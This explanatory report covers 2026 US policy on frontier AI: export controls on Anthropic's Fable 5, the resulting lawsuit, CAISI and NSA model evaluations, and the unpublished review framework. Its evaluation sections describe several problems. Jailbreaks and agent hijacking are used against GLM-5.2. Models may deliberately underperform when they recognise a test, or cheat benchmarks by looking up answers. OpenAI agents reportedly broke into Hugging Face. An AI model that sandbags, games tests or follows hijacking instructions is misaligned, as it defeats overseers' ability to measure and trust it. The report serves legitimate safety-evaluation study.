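Export licensing has been challenged under the First Amendment before. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, and the government required an arms export licence. He argued that this was a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. A federal district court accepted that his source code was speech, according to Mark and Scher.

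The case gives Anthropic's users only limited help, despite its fame. The appeals court did not extend its reasoning to object code, which instructs machines instead of expressing ideas to people. The case is also not binding precedent, because the dispute ended before the Supreme Court considered it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are of little use to human readers.

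Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people write with a model's help. They would treat a government licence for API access as an administrative prior restraint, which courts are more likely to accept if the scheme has procedural safeguards. In film licensing cases, the Supreme Court has required prompt decisions and quick access to a judge. Lutnick's requirement applied "until further notice", and ECRA rules out the usual way of challenging it in court.

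A French student in Boston would have a stronger free-speech claim than a bank in Lyon, because foreigners outside the United States generally can't invoke the First Amendment. The government would reply that the order controlled a powerful tool, whatever the effect on speech. A court could accept that argument, especially if the government had good evidence of danger. The free-speech argument is serious, but it depends on too many unsettled questions to be the best reason for calling the order unlawful.

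### The Berman Amendment

Congress has also protected some information by statute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency, but the act's Berman Amendment bars him from using that power to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films.

ECRA includes this limit, although Harvard Law Review describes it as one that IEEPA has and the EAR lack. Section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code bars the Commerce Department from using its ECRA powers over items that this part of IEEPA protects. The emerging-technology provision, which Lutnick cited, contains a similar prohibition.

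The amendment may still not protect a chatbot. The Treasury Department has long read it as covering works that already exist, not works made to order, and Fable 5 writes its answers only when asked. The amendment also doesn't protect some materials that the government already controls for national security reasons. Officials might argue that the June letter put both models in that group, but that argument would be circular because it relies on the control whose legality is in dispute.

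### Would emergency powers have worked better?

The government could have based the order on IEEPA instead. That law lets the president restrict many kinds of transactions with foreigners, including services, so he wouldn't have to show that remote access is an export. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to keep certain cloud services from customers in Russia.

Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers IEEPA a shakier basis than the EAR for the June order, partly because of the Berman Amendment. Another reason is that the most relevant existing emergency order, Executive Order 13873, was designed for imports and deals with foreign threats to American communications technology. Officials applying it have to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries, and it would be surprising if they chose France. The Treasury Department also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed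 letter.

The president could declare a new emergency under IEEPA and write an order for AI models. That would probably give him a firmer basis for cutting off Russian or Chinese customers, but he would still have to explain why customers in friendly countries were part of the emergency. Lutnick, however, had not invoked IEEPA.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion used Fable 5 to build its product, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a small company can't easily recover what it loses during a suspension.

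Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the Berman Amendment protected Fable 5. Legion asked the court to set aside the order and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

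Legion would have had trouble getting a judge to consider some of its arguments. People who think a federal agency has acted unlawfully usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unauthorised decisions. Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from those provisions. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded his statutory powers, but the second claim rarely succeeds. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute.

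This makes some of the better criticisms of the order hard to use in court. ECRA's policy is to use export controls only to the extent necessary and after fully considering their effect on the economy. The law also recognises that controls imposed by one country work less well when foreigners can get similar items elsewhere. The June order arguably failed these sensible standards, but they are too general for a judge to treat as specific prohibitions. The Berman Amendment is a specific prohibition, but Legion could not be sure that it covered Fable 5.

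Judges might also disagree about how far to trust the government. Two courts have considered the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which involved different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons and sided with it in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Legion had sued in Washington, where trial judges must follow that appeals court.

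*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion voluntarily dropped its suit after Lutnick withdrew the controls. The government therefore never had to defend its reading of "release" before a judge. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and if he did, a customer who wanted to challenge it would have to file a new suit.

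## How does the US government evaluate a frontier model?

When members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler whether BIS had itself analysed the risks of Fable 5, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI tests models that developers choose to share and models that anyone can download. It cannot impose a licence requirement or make a developer hand over a model. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, has had a separate role in judging models' hacking abilities, using classified tests.

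### A testing centre with three names

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. NIST's page for the centre is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but nearly everything the centre published in 2026 calls it CAISI.

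The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still does much of the work it did under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that could threaten national security, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

CAISI first made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In its announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. CAISI has published far fewer than 40 reports, so the public knows little about what it found in most American models.

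Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down without explanation the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer argues that American testing has little influence over what the government does.

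### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

CAISI's methods are clearest in its public reports on Chinese models. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

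The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its own report. CAISI committed to its set before seeing any results, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well, though an American agency might still favour tests that suit American models. Two of CAISI's benchmarks were also private, which made them harder to prepare for.

To turn nine scores into one, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

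p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

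DeepSeek's score trails the American trend by eight months on this scale. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so hacking counted for only a fifth of the result. The only hacking benchmark was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 puzzles in which the model must break into a system, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of them. Although the eight-month figure is reasonable evidence about general ability, it is therefore a weak basis for predicting how soon foreigners could download a dangerous hacking tool.

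### GLM-5.2 and the value of a private test

CAISI's next major report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), treated hacking separately. It found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's help. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

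The table gives some of the scores from that report, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 74 | 75 | 87 | 81 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 42 | 61 | 78 |
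| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | Hacking puzzles | 32 (estimate) | 39 | 48 | 71 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Building attacks on part of the Chrome browser | No score | 21 | 38 | 41 |

The four models all score close to the maximum on the science questions, so that test can no longer separate them. The gaps are much wider on PortBench, which developers have not seen, and on the two hacking benchmarks, which are public but harder.

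Small details of the test set-up can also change a score. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. A government that wrote a fixed score into a rule would also have to specify the prompt, the software that lets the model use tools, and the amount of text the model may process.

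### What the NSA does differently

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), created a second kind of evaluation. The president signed it on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed it.

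The NSA process covers only hacking, while CAISI also looks at biology and chemistry. CAISI has published its task descriptions, scoring method and margins of error. The NSA's threshold and benchmarks are secret, although the order lets the government share assessments with developers and researchers.

Some secrecy makes sense because developers can't train a model to pass a test they have never seen, and hostile governments don't learn which techniques worry American officials. But a test can keep its questions private without hiding the rest of its method, as PortBench does. If the whole process is classified, outsiders can't find out how many attempts a model got or how close it came to the threshold. Developers also can't predict whether a model will exceed a secret score, although they could predict whether it would exceed the 2025 rule's threshold for training operations.

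The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't rely on money from AI developers. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which also runs the NSA, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

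### Was CAISI told to stop publishing?

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some in the administration thought the new executive order assigned another group work CAISI was already doing.

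Republican Senator Ted Budd found the report credible enough to act on. On 30 June, he wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

However, CAISI (2026) published again on 17 July, releasing its GLM-5.2 findings nine days after completing them. A joint report with the UK's AISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) was still citing reports of a halt in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. If there was a complete ban, officials had lifted it or made exceptions by then.

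Both of the July reports were about Chinese models and included some American scores for comparison, so an instruction not to publish evaluations of American models could still have been in force when CAISI released the reports. Whether CAISI can publish those evaluations is the more important question for export controls, because an American company facing a restriction would want the public to see what the government's testers had found.

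### Inside a simulated network attack

Hacking puzzles test one skill at a time. A real attacker has to get from one computer to the next, find passwords and keep track of what has worked. To test this, the UK's AISI built a "cyber range", an artificial network for models to attack, called The Last Ones. It resembles a company's network, with about 20 computers in four connected sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. A test works roughly like this:

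1. The testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack, so the model doesn't have to break in from outside.
2. The model explores the network by issuing commands and reading the results. It looks for a flaw or a password that will let it reach another computer.
3. It continues along a path of 32 steps, which the designers built into the network, without human help. The last step gives it control of the whole network.
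4. The attempt ends when the model succeeds or has used 100 million tokens. The testers record how far it got and run the test again.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then tested a later version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the earlier version was an internal checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, and that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a much stronger version. Some people who disagreed about Mythos Preview's abilities had been reading about different versions.

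AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access to them. It doesn't claim that the model could do the same to a well-run bank, because The Last Ones test has no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### What does three out of ten mean?

An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt can improve the overall odds by trying more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, so the chance of succeeding at least once is about 83 per cent. This calculation suits the artificial network better than a real one, where a failed first attempt may alert the defenders and make the second harder.

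A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts may have a true success rate well above or below 30 per cent. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which here runs from about 7 to about 65 per cent. Any rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were below the range, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were above the range, three or fewer would be equally unlikely.

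The table shows the same calculation for other models that attempted The Last Ones. The figure for Kimi K3 comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Successes in 10 attempts | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3 to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7 to 65% |
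| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | 26 to 88% |

These ranges overlap a great deal. Even the improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time. Other evidence, including Epoch AI's account of the two versions, makes a real improvement much more likely than this calculation alone suggests.

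Suppose a government restricts any model that finishes the attack in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The next table shows how often models with different true success rates would trigger this restriction, and how often they would trigger a stricter rule that requires only one success.

| True success rate | Restricted under "5 of 10" | Restricted under "1 of 10" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 1% of the time | 65% |
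| 30% | 15% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | More than 99% |
| 70% | 95% | More than 99% |

Under the first rule, a model that succeeds half the time would escape restriction in 38 per cent of evaluations. The second rule would restrict nearly all such models, but also most models that succeed only one time in ten. Whether it should restrict those weaker models depends on which threats concern the government. An attacker who could try 50 times without being noticed would have a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even with a weaker model.

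More attempts would narrow the range of compatible success rates. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would be 21 to 40 per cent. But at 100 million tokens each, 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens for a single model on a single test. Evaluators can learn more without running extra attempts by counting the steps completed in each one, which distinguishes a model that reliably reaches step 30 and then stops from one that gets stuck at step 5.

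A test's token limit also affects the result. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more. A model could therefore score below a threshold in a government test but above it when a criminal runs it with more tokens. Because the NSA's threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell how the agency handles either problem.

### Testing whether safeguards hold

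The result of a safeguard evaluation can depend heavily on how a request is worded, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show. CAISI first wrote 30 questions about hacking that openly stated a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on each model, but GLM-5.2 still refused most of the questions.

But CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, which require a working attack on a browser without stating a criminal purpose. The model never refused. A real attacker has no reason to announce a bad motive, so this second result is more worrying.

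CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbreak can make a model agree to help and then give a useless answer. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and more fully than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker but not that the model could help someone make a weapon.

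FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both harmless and harmful uses. The testing company Scale AI developed it with the centre and ran about 30 models on it. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

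CAISI also tests for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2, but the model resisted tailored attacks less well than American models did. This test matters more to a model's owner than to its potential victims. A hospital choosing a model should care about the result, but it has little bearing on whether a foreign spy should have access.

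### How bad is a jailbreak?

In June 2026 Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of Amazon's discovery. The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would score a jailbreak on four criteria: capability gain and breadth, which describe what an attacker gets from it, and ease of weaponization and discoverability, which describe how soon it could cause harm.

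Neither side published scores for the June technique. The ratings below are inferences from their public statements.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It significantly speeds up even experts, compared with existing tools | Low: weaker models could do the same things | High: it unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities |
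| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Low: it unlocked one narrow kind of behaviour | High: it unlocked the model's full cyber abilities |
| Ease of weaponization | One or two attempts are enough to produce an attack | Probably low: the output was routine defensive work | Probably high: the result was close to a working weapon |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Probably low: Amazon's report was not public | Uncertain, but six companies had reportedly managed it |

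The scale would not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about the facts behind the scores. But it does point to an experiment that would have helped, in which testers used Amazon's technique to ask Fable 5 for attacks that weaker models can't produce. If Fable 5 had complied, the capability gain would have been high, regardless of how weaker models handled Amazon's original examples. Repeating the test on several kinds of attack would have measured breadth.

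Anthropic's June proposal also doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. Suppose one researcher finds a jailbreak that unlocks everything and tells nobody. It would score very high on the first two criteria and low on discoverability, so a simple average might rate it as moderate. The discoverability score could go from low to high if the researcher posted the jailbreak online. Capability gain can also fall over time, since a jailbreak offers attackers less once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

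At the end of June the scale was still a draft. Anthropic invited other developers to join, expected their comments to change it, and promised more detail. It also set up a programme on HackerOne, a service through which researchers report security flaws, to collect possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it would start deploying protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Its example was a jailbreak that someone was already using to devastate power grids or banks, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about less extreme cases.

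### What these tests can miss

Testers can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. If Mythos Preview takes over a network during an evaluation, it clearly has that ability. If another model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it in the wrong way.

A model's results on one hacking test may also be a poor guide to its results on another. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target in ExploitBench's 41 browser tasks, whereas the best models did so in about 20. Yet it completed The Last Ones once, so an official who saw only the browser results would have underestimated it. An official could also overestimate a model, because one that does well on an undefended network may fail on one that defenders are monitoring.

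In testing, "elicitation" means getting a model to do its best, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The early version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

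CAISI's capability scores may be too low because the models could still refuse tasks during testing. CAISI had the developers' external filters switched off for the American models, but it left in place the refusals that each model had learned in training. It also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, though anyone with the weights can train them away. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse those models.

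A model might also recognise that it is being tested. It could then look safer than it is by refusing requests that it would accept from a customer, or by deliberately doing badly at hacking. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report doesn't describe a check for this. Repeating the test 100 times wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model could behave the same way every time.

Cheating can inflate scores. CAISI has published research on models that cheat in tests of AI agents. On a public benchmark, for example, a model with internet access might look up a solution instead of working it out. Testers can catch some of this by reading the record of what the model did, but that takes far longer than reading the score, especially when a single attempt runs to 100 million tokens.

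## What does the 2026 review framework ask of developers?

Under the review framework, the government asks developers of the most capable closed models to let it test them before other outsiders can use them, and to choose the first outside users together with officials. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, required agencies to create the framework by 1 August. They met the deadline, but the White House has not published the framework, so what outsiders know about it comes from press reports and a list of documents that the government refused to release.

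### What section 3 provides

Clause (a) covers the classified hacking tests. The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold and become "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other defence officials. The text from the Executive Office of the President does not list the Commerce Department, which contains both BIS and CAISI, among those consulted. The department only advises on the design of the process.

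The order has no other definition of a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that agencies still had to supply one. Developers could tell from the order that hacking ability mattered, but not how much of it would bring a model within the framework.

Clause (b) tells agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

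1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get early access.

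If government testers found a serious problem during the access period, section 3 would not let them block the release or make the developer fix it. The access period has a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that provided a model for three days would still be within the order's terms. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

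The order is similarly vague about trusted partners. Early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. But the order sets no limit on the number of partners, has no rule about foreign partners, and provides no way to settle disagreements between the developer and the government. Anthropic and the administration had already disagreed over the membership of Project Glasswing.

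Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not rule out licence requirements altogether, because section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those laws, ECRA, to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order. The requirement certainly conflicts with the spirit of the order, but the order's wording leaves export controls untouched.

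### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the 30 days of government access run until the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Many summaries get the 30 days wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, both count them to the model's public release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, correctly describes a government preview that comes before any other partner has access.

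The distinction affects how long the public might wait, because the order doesn't limit the time between the partner release and the public one. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives the government the full 30 days, the partners could start using it on 31 March, but everyone else would have to wait until the developer released it more widely.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 gives some idea of how long that might be. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, before agencies had finished the framework, and released it to the public 13 days later. With the same gap, the model in the example would reach the public on 13 April, 43 days after the government first received it, because the 30 days run only to the partner release.

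Hospitals and banks among the partners could use the extra wait to find and repair flaws in their software, but developers have to plan for it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to include the government's access period in their release schedules and customers waiting for new models to prepare for possible delays.

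### From 90 days to 30

The government originally wanted a much longer period: a nearly identical draft from May provided for up to 90 days of access before the partner release, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, so a 90-day review could have used up about three-quarters of a closed model's lead before even partners had access. A 30-day review would use up about a quarter.

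The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office in late May to watch Trump sign the draft order, then abruptly cancelled the ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and other technology figures had lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted", referring to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

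Officials kept working on the text. The government's list of withheld records includes a draft order on AI security dated 24 May, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a small AI news site. Trump signed the final version nine days later.

Lennett identifies the shorter review period as the main change. The clause on licensing was already in the May draft, so the opponents can't take credit for it. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, but neither version of the order created such a power.

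### What do outsiders know about the August framework?

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff briefed those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

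Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who were briefed on that meeting. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relies on several of them. The list of withheld records adds only that the framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The table separates the order's text from the reports.

| Question | June order | August framework, according to press reports |
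|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| What about open-weight models? | No exclusion | Excluded |
| When should developers submit a model? | Before releasing it to other trusted partners | When it is as close as possible to public release |
| Who reviews it? | The NSA's director decides whether it is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
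| How must people handle it during the review? | With protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | In high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government choose them together | Unclear |

It isn't certain that any company has agreed to take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the briefing had agreed to the arrangement. But a few days later, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported that the White House had not announced any agreements.

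### Which models would be covered?

If the reports are accurate, the August definition differs from the one the order led people to expect. Its "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, whereas the order's threshold measures only hacking ability. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard, so it would stop covering a model once competitors had overtaken it, even if the model could still hack into a bank. A fixed threshold would cover every model above it, including many ordinary ones in a few years' time.

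This comparison is hard to take much further because a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The NSA's secret threshold might fill that gap, or the three-part definition might be a simplified version that officials used in the briefing.

The exclusion of open models is clearer, though not complete. Axios reports that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released. That doesn't settle what happens before release, and Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Testing before release is especially useful for these models because a developer can't recall the weights if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

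The exclusion makes sense for Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. But this doesn't explain why it would leave out American developers of open models. Nvidia is one of the largest, and its staff attended the briefing.

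The exclusion may be temporary. Officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

### What would a developer have to do?

The most demanding rule might be the limit on access during the review. Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but apparently did not specify whose employees. Nolan thinks this means the developer's own staff. If so, a company that uses an unreleased model to write code or do research would have to stop, or at least reduce, that use for up to 30 days. That would be expensive, but it would address a real risk, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased model.

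The rule might instead apply to government employees. The order calls for protection against insider risk when a developer gives the government access to a model, and an access log would help find an official who leaked the model. This reading fits the order better, and developers would be more willing to volunteer if the rule worked this way. The public reports don't show which reading is correct.

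Officials prefer to test models that are nearly finished. Testing an early version can underestimate how capable the model will be on release, as AISI's tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview suggested. However, testing late leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find, and does not address risks during development. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that any model that reaches the state of the art on the NSA's benchmark should be subject to disclosure, whatever its stage of development.

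A participating company would also need staff who can work with classified tests. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers obtain security clearances and decide in advance how to protect their intellectual property during the review. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attempts to break its safeguards. It also warns that collecting these details in federal computer systems could make those systems a target.

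The order does not penalize developers that decline, but Levi and colleagues think those developers might be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other companies' models. They see Lutnick's treatment of Anthropic as another reason to doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice.

### Has the White House published the framework?

The 2026 review framework appears to be unpublished as of early December 2026. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and Conner (2026) reported the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*.

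Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the complete framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Combined FOIA Requests*). It sued on 1 September, and by mid-September the government had produced 132 pages of records. The AI researcher Gary Marcus received a copy from the group and wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

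On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied to Protect Democracy's request on behalf of itself, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. Bot Mutiny reports that ONCD had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Protect Democracy had by then narrowed its request, but still wanted the documents identifying the trusted partners and the government's legal authority for the framework.

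The government cited three exemptions for the framework itself, covering classified information, information that another law protects from disclosure, and privileged communications within the government. These claims are hard to reconcile with the White House official's statements in August. The official defended the decision not to publish by saying that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, which suggests that at least some of the framework was unclassified. The third exemption mainly protects drafts and advice that precede a decision, but the official had called the framework complete.

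Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also requested a copy. He told the Daily Signal that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". The government could reply that officials are still revising the framework. A judge who accepted some of the exemptions could still order the government to release the parts they don't cover.

### The dispute over secrecy

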